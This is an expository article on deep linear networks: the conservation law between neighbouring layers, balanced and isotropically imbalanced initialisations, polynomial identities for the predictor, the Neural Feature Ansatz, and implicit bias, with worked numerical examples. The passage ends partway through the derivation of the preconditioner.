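# How depth changes what a linear network learns: products of layers and the bias toward low rank

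## Deep linear networks and the balance between their layers

A deep linear network is a neural network with several layers and no activation functions. In an ordinary neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies an activation function, which is a nonlinear function such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. A deep linear network only does the multiplications. Since a product of matrices is also a matrix, a single layer could compute the same output.

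The extra layers still change the outcome of training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In a deep linear network it moves each matrix separately, and the path their product takes depends on the number of matrices. When more than one solution fits the data, a deep network and a single matrix can therefore reach different solutions after training on the same examples. A deeper nonlinear network may train differently simply because it can represent more functions. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) uses linear networks to rule out this explanation, since extra layers don't let them represent more functions.

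Much of the literature is about whether depth favours simple solutions, meaning end-to-end matrices of low rank or predictors that rely on only a few inputs. The answer depends on the architecture, the loss function, the starting weights and whether training penalises large weights. Most of the analysis relies on one conservation law, which relates the size and orientation of each layer to those of its neighbour.

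### From layers to one matrix

Let x be an input with d coordinates and let the network have k outputs. The depth L counts every weight layer, including the last. The network computes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 x,

and the product W = W_L ⋯ W_1, a matrix with k rows and d columns, is its end-to-end map. In a network with one output the last layer is a single row. Written as a column, that row is the readout a, and the whole network reduces to f(x) = βᵀx, with the coefficient vector

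β = W_1ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ a.

Each entry of β is the coefficient on one input coordinate, as in ordinary linear regression.

The product can equal any k × d matrix as long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, because one layer can hold the desired matrix while the others are identity matrices padded with zeros to the right shape. If a hidden layer of width r is narrower than both, the product has rank at most r. With a single output, hidden layers of width one are enough. Depth therefore adds nothing to the set of available predictors.

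The training loss ℓ depends on the layers only through their product W. For squared error, ℓ is a convex function of W, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two matrices never exceeds the average of its values at the two. It is not convex as a function of the separate layers. For example, if two layers have one weight each, a and w, and the loss is ½(aw − 1)², then the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss zero, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss ½. The same happens in deeper networks, because flipping the signs of two layers leaves the product unchanged, while the midpoint between the two settings has a product of zero.

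The origin in this example is also a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. With two layers, a small nudge is enough to escape it, since the loss curves downward in some direction. With three weights u, v and w, the loss near the origin is approximately ½ − uvw, which is flat to second order. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the usual style of proof therefore fails for three or more layers, because it relies on every bad stationary point having a direction of downward curvature. They instead follow the path that training takes from a given start, which requires knowing where that path can go.

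In the scalar product b = a·w, many pairs of weights give the same predictor. The pairs (2, 3), (6, 1), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all give b = 6, as does every other point on the hyperbola aw = 6. Matrices allow even more freedom, because replacing W_l by G W_l and W_{l+1} by W_{l+1}G⁻¹ changes no prediction for any invertible matrix G. One layer can therefore grow without limit while its neighbour shrinks, without changing the loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, describe how this complicated earlier proofs of convergence, some of which added a penalty to keep two layers similar in size. In their experiments on a product of two matrices, plain gradient descent converged about as fast without the penalty as with it, and the ratio between the sizes of the two layers stayed constant.

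### Rank, and problems with many answers

Any matrix W factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect without stretching) and Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the non-negative singular values of W. W turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares or, equivalently, of the squared entries of W.

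Rank can be misleading when studying training because it counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. A matrix with singular values 10 and 0.0001 has rank two, as does one with 10 and 10. Effective rank accounts for these sizes by taking the exponential of the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. Two equal singular values give exactly 2, while 10 and 0.1 give about 1.06. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, instead count how many singular values, largest first, it takes to reach 95 per cent of their sum, and report that count as a fraction of the total number.

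Rank and sparsity matter when a problem is underdetermined, meaning that the data don't determine a unique predictor. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with the target 2. Then β = (1, 0) fits it exactly, and so do (0, 2), (0.8, 0.4) and every other point on the line 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. A predictor that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating solution. Recovering a matrix from some of its entries is the same kind of problem. If three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1 and the fourth is missing, any number can fill the gap, but only 1 gives a matrix of rank one.

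An explicit penalty can select among interpolating solutions. The common choice is weight decay, which in its basic form adds (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, where the user sets the strength λ. But training selects a solution even without a penalty. In the one-example problem, gradient descent on a single layer, starting from β = 0, only adds multiples of x = (2, 1) to β. It must therefore end at (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss does not include that sum. It does not reach the sparse solution (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. A training method's preference for some solutions over others, with no penalty added, is called its implicit bias. Whether depth shifts this bias, say from (0.8, 0.4) toward (1, 0), depends on the path that training takes.

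### The conservation law

The mathematics is cleanest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The weights then move along a smooth curve:

dW_l/dt = −∂ℓ/∂W_l for every layer l.

In the scalar case, b = a·w is the product of two weights. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to b, then under gradient flow the chain rule gives da/dt = −g w and dw/dt = −g a. Both a² and w² therefore change at the rate −2g a w, so their difference a² − w² keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the loss and data.

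The difference a² − w² stays fixed during training, so its starting value determines which of the many possible weight pairs training reaches. Suppose the best fit to the data is b = aw = 6. From a start at (0.1, 0.1), the difference is zero and training ends with a = w = √6, about 2.45 each. From a start at (3, 0), the difference is 9 and training ends with a = √12 and w = √3, about 3.46 and 1.73. Both end points give the same predictor. The weights also affect how fast b changes, because its rate is −(a² + w²)g, where g is the ordinary gradient with respect to b. At b = 6, the multiplier a² + w² is 13 for the pair (2, 3) and 37 for the pair (6, 1). With a single coefficient, the multiplier affects only the speed, but with many coefficients it becomes a matrix, which can turn the direction of motion and so change the solution at which training stops.

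The law for matrices is the following. Under gradient flow, for every pair of neighbouring layers,

W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ

never changes. Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived it in 2018 on the way to their equation for the motion of the end-to-end map, and the proof takes a few lines. Let H be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W_{l+1}W_l of the two layers. By the chain rule,

dW_{l+1}/dt = −H W_lᵀ and dW_l/dt = −W_{l+1}ᵀ H.

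Multiply the first equation on the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ and the second on the right by W_lᵀ. Both right-hand sides become −W_{l+1}ᵀ H W_lᵀ, so

W_{l+1}ᵀ (dW_{l+1}/dt) = (dW_l/dt) W_lᵀ.

Adding the transpose of each side to that side turns the left side into the time derivative of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} and the right side into the time derivative of W_lW_lᵀ. The two derivatives are equal, so the difference between the two matrices is constant.

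The argument assumes nothing about the loss except that it has a gradient, and the other layers enter the argument only through H. Du and colleagues concluded that the law holds for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. They also found a weaker law for layers separated by a rectifier, the function that sets negative values to zero. In that case, the sum of the squared weights entering each hidden neuron minus the sum of the squared weights leaving it stays constant. For a hidden layer of width 100, the weaker law fixes 100 numbers, while the linear law fixes a symmetric 100 × 100 matrix, which has 5,050 independent entries.

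### Balanced layers and isotropic imbalance

Neighbouring layers are balanced if the conserved difference is zero, so that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ. In the scalar example, a and w then have equal magnitude. For matrices, the two layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the directions in which W_l produces its output are the directions in which W_{l+1} stretches its input. If every pair of neighbours is balanced, the singular values multiply along the chain, and each layer's nonzero singular values are the L-th roots of those of W. W then determines the size of every layer, so we can write the motion of W without reference to the individual weights.

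In a network with one output, full balance forces every hidden layer to have rank at most one. The matrix aaᵀ has rank at most one, so balance between the readout and the layer below it imposes the same limit on W_{L−1}, which imposes it on W_{L−2}, and so on down to the first layer. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, note that all layers would have to satisfy this at the start as well as throughout training. Randomly initialized hidden layers do not start with rank at most one.

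Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, use a looser condition that admits hidden layers of full rank. All hidden widths equal the input dimension, all layers before the readout are balanced with one another, and the readout is out of balance by the same amount in every direction:

aaᵀ − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = δI,

where I is the identity matrix and the number δ is the imbalance. Because the left side is a conserved quantity, the condition persists under gradient flow with the same δ. An easy way to satisfy it is to set a = 0 and W_l = αO_l, with each O_l a random orthogonal matrix and α a positive scale. Then W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} and W_lW_lᵀ both equal α²I, so the hidden layers are balanced, and the readout condition gives δ = −α².

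A network that starts this way predicts zero for every input, but training does not stall. The gradient for each hidden layer contains a factor of a and vanishes at first, while the gradient for a itself passes through the orthogonal layers undiminished, so the readout moves first and the hidden layers follow. The balance condition leaves the hidden layers little freedom in how they move. Rearranging it gives W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = aaᵀ + α²I, so one singular value of W_{L−1} equals √(‖a‖² + α²) and all the others stay at α throughout training. Every earlier layer has the same singular values because the layers are balanced. These relations make it easy to write the squared norm of β as a polynomial in ‖a‖² and its outer product ββᵀ as a polynomial in W_1ᵀW_1.

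δ cannot be positive when the hidden layers are wider than one neuron. If it were, aaᵀ would equal δI plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so it would have full rank, but its rank is at most one. With isotropic imbalance and one output, the hidden layers are therefore always the heavier side.

### When balance is a fair assumption

The most common justification for assuming balance is that the initial weights are small. If they are all of the order of a small number s, the initial imbalance is of order s². Gradient flow keeps this imbalance constant while the layers grow to fit the data, so it becomes negligible relative to the weights. In their convergence analysis, Arora and colleagues call a network approximately balanced when the Frobenius norm of every conserved difference is below a set tolerance. They show that independent Gaussian weights meet any given tolerance with high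 probability if their standard deviation is small enough.

Du and colleagues illustrate the effect with a three-layer rectifier network, for which the law conserves the differences between the layers' squared Frobenius norms. In one run, every initial weight had variance 0.0001, so the squared norms started at roughly 10, 1 and 0.1 because the layers differ in size. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two had grown only from about 9 to 9.85, while their ratio had fallen from about 10 to 1.2.

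Small initial weights can slow training because they put the network close to the flat stationary point at the origin. Arora, Golowich and colleagues trained linear networks of three and eight layers on a regression task with 128 input features and varied the standard deviation of the initial weights. Training was fast only within a certain range, which was narrow for eight layers; outside it the network failed to converge within a million steps. To fix this, they drew the end-to-end matrix at random, computed its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and gave each layer the factor Σ^{1/L}, with U going to the last layer and Vᵀ to the first. This balances the layers exactly without making the product tiny, and both networks then converged quickly at nearly every scale tried.

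Wide layers with standard Gaussian initialisation are nearly balanced entry by entry, but far from balanced in norm. Kunin and colleagues remark that isotropic imbalance arises naturally in very wide networks under this initialisation, with variance inversely proportional to width. Each entry of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ does shrink toward zero as the width grows, but the number of entries grows faster. For two independent square layers of width n and entries of variance 1/n, the Frobenius norm of the difference is about √(2n), which is also about the norm of W_lW_lᵀ itself. The orthogonal construction, by contrast, satisfies the balance condition exactly.

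Weight decay removes imbalance without any condition on the start. It adds the term −λW_l to the motion of each layer. The terms involving H cancel as before, and what is left is that the conserved difference, call it D, obeys dD/dt = −2λD. Therefore

D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0).

Kobayashi and colleagues prove this for a product of two matrices inside an arbitrary model and observe that the same proof covers deeper linear networks. They also show that the balance is exact at any stationary point of the penalised loss. The decay can be slow in practice. One step of size η advances time by η, so with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001 the imbalance halves about every 3,500 steps. The isotropic δ decays at the same rate as the rest of the imbalance, so in a network with one output, if the weights stay bounded, weight decay drives every hidden layer toward rank at most one, regardless of the data.

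Real training takes finite steps, and finite steps break the law. For the scalar product, one step of size η multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²g², so a balanced pair stays balanced and an unbalanced one becomes slightly less so. Matrices are less well behaved. One step adds

η²(W_l HᵀH W_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀ HHᵀ W_{l+1})

to the conserved difference, and this can create imbalance where there was none. The terms proportional to η cancel, though, so the drift per step is of order η², and over a fixed stretch of training time it adds up to something of order η. Du and colleagues had a second run of their rectifier network in which all three layers began with squared norms near 0.1. The norms ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68, a discrepancy of about 2 per cent. For the factorisation of a matrix into two factors they also proved that the imbalance stays below a chosen bound forever if the start is small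 and the step size falls like 1/t. A falling schedule helps because the squares of such steps have a finite sum.

Gradient descent must stay near the path of gradient flow as well as near balance. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, treat gradient descent as a numerical method that approximates this path by short straight segments. The error depends mainly on how strongly the loss curves downward along the path, because downward curvature pushes neighbouring paths apart. On a general non-convex loss, the step size needed to stay close to the path can shrink exponentially with training time, which would make gradient flow a poor guide. They prove that for deep linear and rectifier networks that start near zero, the downward curvature along the path is far milder than at arbitrary points. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing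 the step size often changed the path only slightly. These results give decent support for using gradient flow to study such networks at moderate step sizes, but not at large ones.

If the layers have different learning rates, training conserves a modified quantity. For the scalar product, it is a² times the learning rate of w, minus w² times the learning rate of a. Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately, breaks the cancellation in the proof, and no exact law replaces it. Even with Adam, weight decay seems to restore approximate balance. Kobayashi and colleagues used both to train a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention layers contain pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly, and the imbalance within these pairs vanished faster when the decay was stronger. In the published weights of Llama 2, a language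 model with seven billion parameters, they found that the corresponding rows of paired matrices mostly had nearly equal norms, as balance requires.

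## The predictor's norm and outer product as polynomials in two layers

If a network with one output has isotropic imbalance, its middle layers drop out of two basic quantities. The squared norm ‖β‖² depends only on the length of the readout a and on the imbalance δ. The outer product ββᵀ, the d × d matrix with entries β_iβ_j, depends only on the first layer and on δ. Kunin and colleagues prove both facts for networks whose hidden layers are all as wide as the input:

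‖β‖² = ‖a‖² (‖a‖² − δ)^(L−1),

ββᵀ = (W_1ᵀW_1)^L + δ (W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−1).

In their notation, L is the number of hidden matrices, so the exponents are L and L + 1. Gradient flow preserves the balance conditions, so both identities hold throughout training.

### How the product telescopes

The proof uses two conditions. Neighbouring hidden layers satisfy W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ, and the readout satisfies aaᵀ − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = δI. For the norm, write out the square:

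‖β‖² = aᵀ W_{L−1} ⋯ W_2 W_1 W_1ᵀ W_2ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ a.

The first layer appears only in the centre, as W_1W_1ᵀ. Replace it with W_2ᵀW_2, and the centre becomes

W_2 (W_2ᵀW_2) W_2ᵀ = (W_2W_2ᵀ)².

Since W_2W_2ᵀ equals W_3ᵀW_3, the next replacement gives W_3(W_3ᵀW_3)²W_3ᵀ = (W_3W_3ᵀ)³. Each step removes one layer and raises the power by one. After the last hidden layer,

‖β‖² = aᵀ (W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ)^(L−1) a = aᵀ (aaᵀ − δI)^(L−1) a.

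The vector a is an eigenvector of aaᵀ − δI with eigenvalue ‖a‖² − δ, because aaᵀa = ‖a‖²a. Each of the L − 1 factors therefore contributes ‖a‖² − δ, and the remaining aᵀa contributes ‖a‖².

The outer product collapses in the other direction, toward the first layer. Start from

ββᵀ = W_1ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ (aaᵀ) W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1

and replace aaᵀ with W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ + δI, which splits the expression into two terms. The term with δ has W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1} at its centre. This equals W_{L−2}W_{L−2}ᵀ, and repeating the replacement leads to (W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−1). The other term has (W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1})² at its centre, one factor more, and so it ends as (W_1ᵀW_1)^L.

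The printed proof of the norm identity mistakenly uses d, the input dimension, as the exponent. The correct exponent is the number of hidden matrices, as in the statement of the lemma.

A three-layer network with a = (√3, 0) and W_1 = W_2 = diag(2, 1) illustrates both polynomials. The hidden layers are balanced. Since aaᵀ = diag(3, 0) and W_2W_2ᵀ = diag(4, 1), the readout condition holds with δ = −1. Multiplying out the layers gives β = (4√3, 0), so ‖β‖² = 48. The first polynomial also gives 3 · (3 + 1)² = 48. Since W_1ᵀW_1 = diag(4, 1), the second polynomial has eigenvalues 64 − 16 = 48 and 1 − 1 = 0, the same as those of ββᵀ.

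This example would not reveal the misprint, because d and the number of hidden matrices are both 2. If we add a third input coordinate, with a = (√3, 0, 0) and W_1 = W_2 = diag(2, 1, 1), ‖β‖² is still 48, but an exponent of d = 3 would give 192.

### The spectrum of the first layer

In the two-coordinate example, W_1 has rank two, while ββᵀ has rank one, as the outer product of a nonzero vector with itself always does. A full-rank first layer can produce a rank-one outer product because the polynomial s^L + δs^(L−1) factors as s^(L−1)(s + δ), which is zero at s = −δ. ββᵀ therefore maps every eigenvector of W_1ᵀW_1 with eigenvalue −δ to zero.

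All directions but one have that eigenvalue, because all but one of the first layer's singular values equal √(−δ). If β is not zero, the polynomial sends the remaining eigenvalue, ‖a‖² − δ, to ‖β‖², so its eigenvector must be the direction u = β/‖β‖. Therefore

W_1ᵀW_1 = −δI + ‖a‖² uuᵀ.

In the example, this is I + 3uuᵀ with u = (1, 0). The first layer scales inputs along u by √(‖a‖² − δ) and inputs perpendicular to u by √(−δ). The layers above it cancel the perpendicular part.

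Only a chain of single neurons, which has no perpendicular directions, can have a positive δ. For example, in a two-layer chain with a = 2 and W_1 = 1, δ is 3, and the norm identity correctly gives 4 · (4 − 3) = 4.

How close W_1 comes to rank one depends on the size of δ relative to ‖a‖². Suppose there are 100 inputs and ‖a‖² = 1. If δ = −0.01, W_1 has one singular value near 1 and 99 equal to 0.1, and its effective rank is about 88. If δ = −0.000001, the effective rank is about 2. With one output, the predictor is a single vector, and it can be the same vector in both cases, so we can't infer the rank of the hidden layers from the rank of the predictor.

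### Recovering the layers from the predictor

An equation for the motion of β alone requires the reverse calculation, from β and δ to the layers. Given the formula for W_1ᵀW_1, the only unknown is the number s = ‖a‖², which solves

s (s − δ)^(L−1) = ‖β‖².

For δ ≤ 0 the left side increases steadily from zero as s grows, so there is exactly one non-negative solution. With two layers the equation is quadratic, and

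‖a‖² = ½ (δ + √(δ² + 4‖β‖²)).

The corresponding formula for the first layer in Kunin and colleagues is also a square root:

W_1ᵀW_1 = −(δ/2) I + √(ββᵀ + (δ²/4) I),

where the root of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and takes the root of each eigenvalue. With L layers the equation has degree L. In the three-layer example it reads s(s + 1)² = 48, and the solution is s = 3. From five layers on there is in general no solution formula made of roots. A computer still finds s easily, because the left side only increases, but an analysis on paper loses its closed form.

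The equation simplifies when one term dominates. If ‖β‖^(2/L) is much larger than |δ|, then ‖a‖² is close to ‖β‖^(2/L), as if the layers were balanced. If it is much smaller, ‖a‖² is close to ‖β‖²/|δ|^(L−1), and the hidden layers act almost as a fixed multiplier on the readout. At δ = 0 the solution is a pure power:

‖a‖² = ‖β‖^(2/L) and W_1ᵀW_1 = ‖β‖^(2/L) uuᵀ.

Every layer then has rank one, with the single nonzero singular value ‖β‖^(1/L).

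### Where the derivation breaks

The telescoping depends on balance between the hidden layers. If we change only W_1 in the three-layer example, to diag(1, 2), the readout condition still holds with δ = −1, but β becomes (2√3, 0) and ‖β‖² falls from 48 to 12. The first replacement fails because W_1W_1ᵀ = diag(1, 4) while W_2ᵀW_2 = diag(4, 1).

Suppose instead that the hidden layers are balanced but the readout's imbalance differs between directions. The product still telescopes to aᵀ(W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ)^(L−1)a, but a need not be an eigenvector of the matrix in the middle, so ‖a‖² alone no longer determines ‖β‖². For example, if the hidden layers stay at diag(2, 1) and the readout turns from (√3, 0) to (0, √3), ‖a‖² stays at 3 but ‖β‖² falls from 48 to 3.

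Random Gaussian weights have the same problem, because even very wide layers satisfy the lemma's condition only entry by entry. If every layer has width n and entries of variance 1/n, each entry of the readout's imbalance approaches the corresponding entry of −I as n grows, so δ should be −1. At the start, ‖a‖² and ‖β‖² are both close to 1, but the norm identity with δ = −1 gives 2^(L−1), which is four times too large for three layers. The error in the second identity is larger still. For three layers, the trace of its right side is about 3n, while the trace of ββᵀ is about 1.

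The inversion relies on square width, although the telescoping does not. For example, in a two-layer network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and a = (√3, 0), the rows of W_1 can be (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), or (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both choices give δ = −1 and β = (2√3, 0, 0) and satisfy the two identities. But W_1ᵀW_1 is diag(4, 1, 0) for the first and diag(4, 0, 1) for the second, so β and δ no longer determine the first layer.

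δ cannot be negative when the hidden layers are wider than the input. A negative δ would give W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ full rank, and balance would require W_1 to have the same rank, which is impossible because W_1 has only d columns. With one output, δ must then be 0, so the lemma with nonzero δ does not cover the common design in which every hidden layer is wider than the input.

The argument uses gradient flow only to preserve the conditions that hold at the start of training. Finite steps disturb these conditions, most visibly at the beginning. From the orthogonal start, with a = 0 and W_l = αO_l, the first step changes only the readout. This makes β nonzero but leaves W_1ᵀW_1 at α²I, where the second polynomial equals zero, so the identity misses all of ββᵀ. As long as the gradient with respect to β stays roughly constant, the polynomial after k steps gives a fraction (k − 1)/k of the true outer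 product, which is half after two steps and 99 per cent after a hundred. Arora and colleagues concede that, for their own equation, the small learning rates and initial weights used in practice meet the assumptions only to a certain extent.

### Several outputs

A network with several outputs has a matrix W_L in place of the row aᵀ, and the same replacements work. If all neighbouring layers are balanced, including the last pair, the product collapses to WᵀW = (W_1ᵀW_1)^L, and so

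W_1ᵀW_1 = (WᵀW)^(1/L).

The root is unambiguous because a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues has exactly one L-th root that is also symmetric without negative eigenvalues. For example, if three balanced layers multiply to W = diag(8, 1), then W_1ᵀW_1 = diag(4, 1), so the first layer has singular values 2 and 1.

The first layer, W_1, has the same rank as W, but its singular values are closer together, and the gap shrinks further as the network gets deeper. With five layers, a singular value of 0.0001 in W becomes about 0.16 in W_1. A single layer can therefore look far from low rank even when the end-to-end map is very nearly low rank.

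When the imbalance at the last layer is isotropic, the extra term δ(W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−1) returns. Here δ can be positive if the last hidden layer has no more neurons than there are outputs.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The formula for W_1ᵀW_1 is an exact case of a broader conjecture about trained networks, including nonlinear ones. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes each layer weight its inputs by how strongly they affect the output. They measured this influence with the average gradient outer product,

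G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. The leading eigenvectors of G are the directions in which a small change of the input changes the output most. According to the conjecture, called the Neural Feature Ansatz, W_1ᵀW_1 is proportional to a power G^α after training, and the same relation holds at every later layer if the gradient is with respect to that layer's input.

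The 2022 version used proportionality, α = 1. Its main evidence came from rectifier networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The researchers subtracted the initial weights before computing W_lᵀW_l, which reduces their influence. They also used the matrices to find out what a network relies on. In a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the test accuracy by 3.66 per cent, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.22 per cent.

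Tansley and colleagues report that the version published in *Science* in 2024 proposed α = 1/2 and proved it for balanced two-layer linear networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the same exponent and adds that the alignment is typically high but imperfect, and varies with the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure.

In a linear network the gradient is the same at every input, so G is ββᵀ with one output and, in the natural extension, WᵀW with several. The balanced formula above is the ansatz with α = 1/L, and the exponent 1/2 is its two-layer case. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) proves this for any depth, with exponent 1/(L − l + 1) at layer l. This exponent makes sense because the layers from l upward form a balanced network of L − l + 1 layers. In 2025, Tansley and colleagues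 proved the result for the first layer and extended it to unbalanced starts with weight decay.

Proportionality cannot distinguish these exponents in a linear network with one output, because every positive power of ββᵀ is a multiple of uuᵀ. If the first layer is proportional to one power, it is proportional to all of them. The two-layer linear proofs of 2022 do not conflict with 1/2 or 1/L, because they cover networks with one output whose first layer starts at zero. Proportionality can distinguish the exponents only when the network has at least two different nonzero singular values.

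Isotropic imbalance with negative δ violates the ansatz for every exponent, since −δI + ‖a‖²uuᵀ has full rank and no power of ββᵀ does. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of agreement, can be high despite this violation. It treats each matrix as a long vector of its entries and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the worked example, W_1ᵀW_1 = diag(4, 1) and ββᵀ have a similarity of 4/√17, or about 0.97, although the first matrix has rank two and the second has rank one.

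Wrong exponents can also give a high similarity. For three balanced layers with W = diag(8, 1), the correct exponent 1/3 gives a similarity of 1, but 1/2 gives 0.993 and 1 gives 0.974. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence for the ansatz, and even weaker evidence for a particular exponent. Varying α and finding where the similarity peaks is more informative.

Tansley and colleagues ran this test. Their target functions took 20 inputs but depended on only five directions, and most experiments used 2,048 training points. Each network had several linear layers of width 64, then one rectifier and a readout, and they used the gradients of the linear part alone for the comparison. With a balanced start, the similarity peaked at α = 1/L for every strength of weight decay they tried, but with the standard unbalanced start it peaked there only if the decay was strong enough. This supports the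 exponent 1/L for the linear part under stochastic gradient descent, which is far from the gradient flow that the theorem assumes. In one run with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the similarity at α = 1/5 was already 0.915 before training, so it can be high without any learning. It rose to 1.000 after training.

Their proof for weight decay uses the same telescoping and tracks the errors. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss, so the weights stay bounded. Each replacement of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} by W_lW_lᵀ introduces an error proportional to the current imbalance, which falls like e^(−2λt). After all the replacements, the difference between G and (W_1ᵀW_1)^L is still at most of order e^(−2λt).

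Taking L-th roots weakens the guarantee to e^(−2λt/L), because a root magnifies errors near zero. With five layers, an error of 0.00001 in an eigenvalue that should be zero becomes 0.1. Convergence can be faster than this bound, though. With one output and isotropic imbalance, the gap between W_1ᵀW_1 and (ββᵀ)^(1/L) is −δ in each direction perpendicular to u and roughly −δ/L along u, so it closes at the full rate e^(−2λt) as long as the readout does not shrink to zero. In the experiments, deeper networks did align more slowly, and momentum sped up alignment.

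For nonlinear networks the ansatz is not a theorem. Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs, the function

f(x) = max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2).

A network with two hidden rectifier neurons and no constant terms represents max(x_1, 0) + max(x_2, 0) exactly, with W_1 = I and a = (1, 1). Any other network of this width that represents the function differs only in the order of the neurons or in the scaling of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so W_1ᵀW_1 is always diagonal. If the inputs fall equally often in the four quadrants, the gradient is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The matrix G then has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. Every positive power of G has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so none matches W_1ᵀW_1, even though the network fits the function perfectly. The linear proof fails because the input determines which rectifiers are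 active. Averaging over these activation patterns changes the readout's outer product before it reaches the first layer, and no balance condition compensates for this.

Extra width can make the ansatz hold in this example. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight zero leaves the predictions unchanged, but W_1ᵀW_1 now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, which is exactly 4G. So in a wide network, whether the ansatz holds depends on which of the equivalent weights training selects, not only on the learned function. Weight decay would work against this solution, because it shrinks the third neuron's incoming weights, and no gradient reaches them through an outgoing weight of zero. The counterexample shows that the ansatz can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary training. The correlations measured in 2022 suggest that approximate agreement is common.

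How closely a predictor's gradients match the target's is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Adding a large constant to a perfect predictor makes it inaccurate but leaves G unchanged. Conversely, the predictor f(x) = x_2 is within 1/n of the target x_2 + cos(n²x_1)/n everywhere, but in the direction of x_1 its G is zero while the target's grows like n².

Some later work does without the assumption of balance. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the imbalance between neighbouring layers in its analysis. It also discusses the FACT framework, short for Features at Convergence Theorem, which derives relations between weights and features from the condition that the gradient is zero at the end of training. For a linear network with weight decay, such a relation takes one line. At a stationary point λW_1 = −∂ℓ/∂W_1, and multiplying on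 the left by W_1ᵀ gives

λ W_1ᵀW_1 = −Wᵀ (∂ℓ/∂W).

This holds for any starting weights and any optimiser that reaches such a point. With one output, the right side is −β(∂ℓ/∂β)ᵀ, which has rank at most one, so the full-rank term −δI cannot remain there.

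## Why a fully connected network with one output gains no preference for sparsity

A fully connected linear network with one output, trained on squared loss from very small weights, ends at the interpolating β with the smallest sum of squared entries, just as a single layer started at zero does. This follows from an equation for the motion of β that does not involve the individual layers. Depth still changes how fast β moves and which path it takes.

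Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y hold the targets. The loss is ½‖Xβ − y‖², and its gradient with respect to β is g = Xᵀ(Xβ − y). Under gradient flow a single layer obeys dβ/dt = −g. A deeper network obeys

dβ/dt = −M g,

where M, the preconditioner, is a d × d matrix that depends on the current weights.

### How the layers combine into a preconditioner

β changes because every layer changes, so M is a sum with one term per layer. The readout moves at the rate da/dt = −W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 g. Multiplying by W_1ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ gives its contribution to dβ/dt, and if the hidden layers are balanced, the product telescopes to −(W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−1) g.

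For hidden layer l, the layers below it supply the matrix (W_1ᵀW_1)^(l−1). The layers above it supply a number, the squared length of W_{l+1}ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ a. Under isotropic imbalance, the norm identity for a shallower network gives this number as ‖a‖²(‖a‖² − δ)^(L−1−l). Adding the terms, with k = L − 1 − l, gives the formula of Kunin and colleagues:

M = (W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−1) + ‖a‖² Σ_{k=0}^{L−2} (‖a‖² − δ)^k (W_1ᵀW_1)^(L−2−k).

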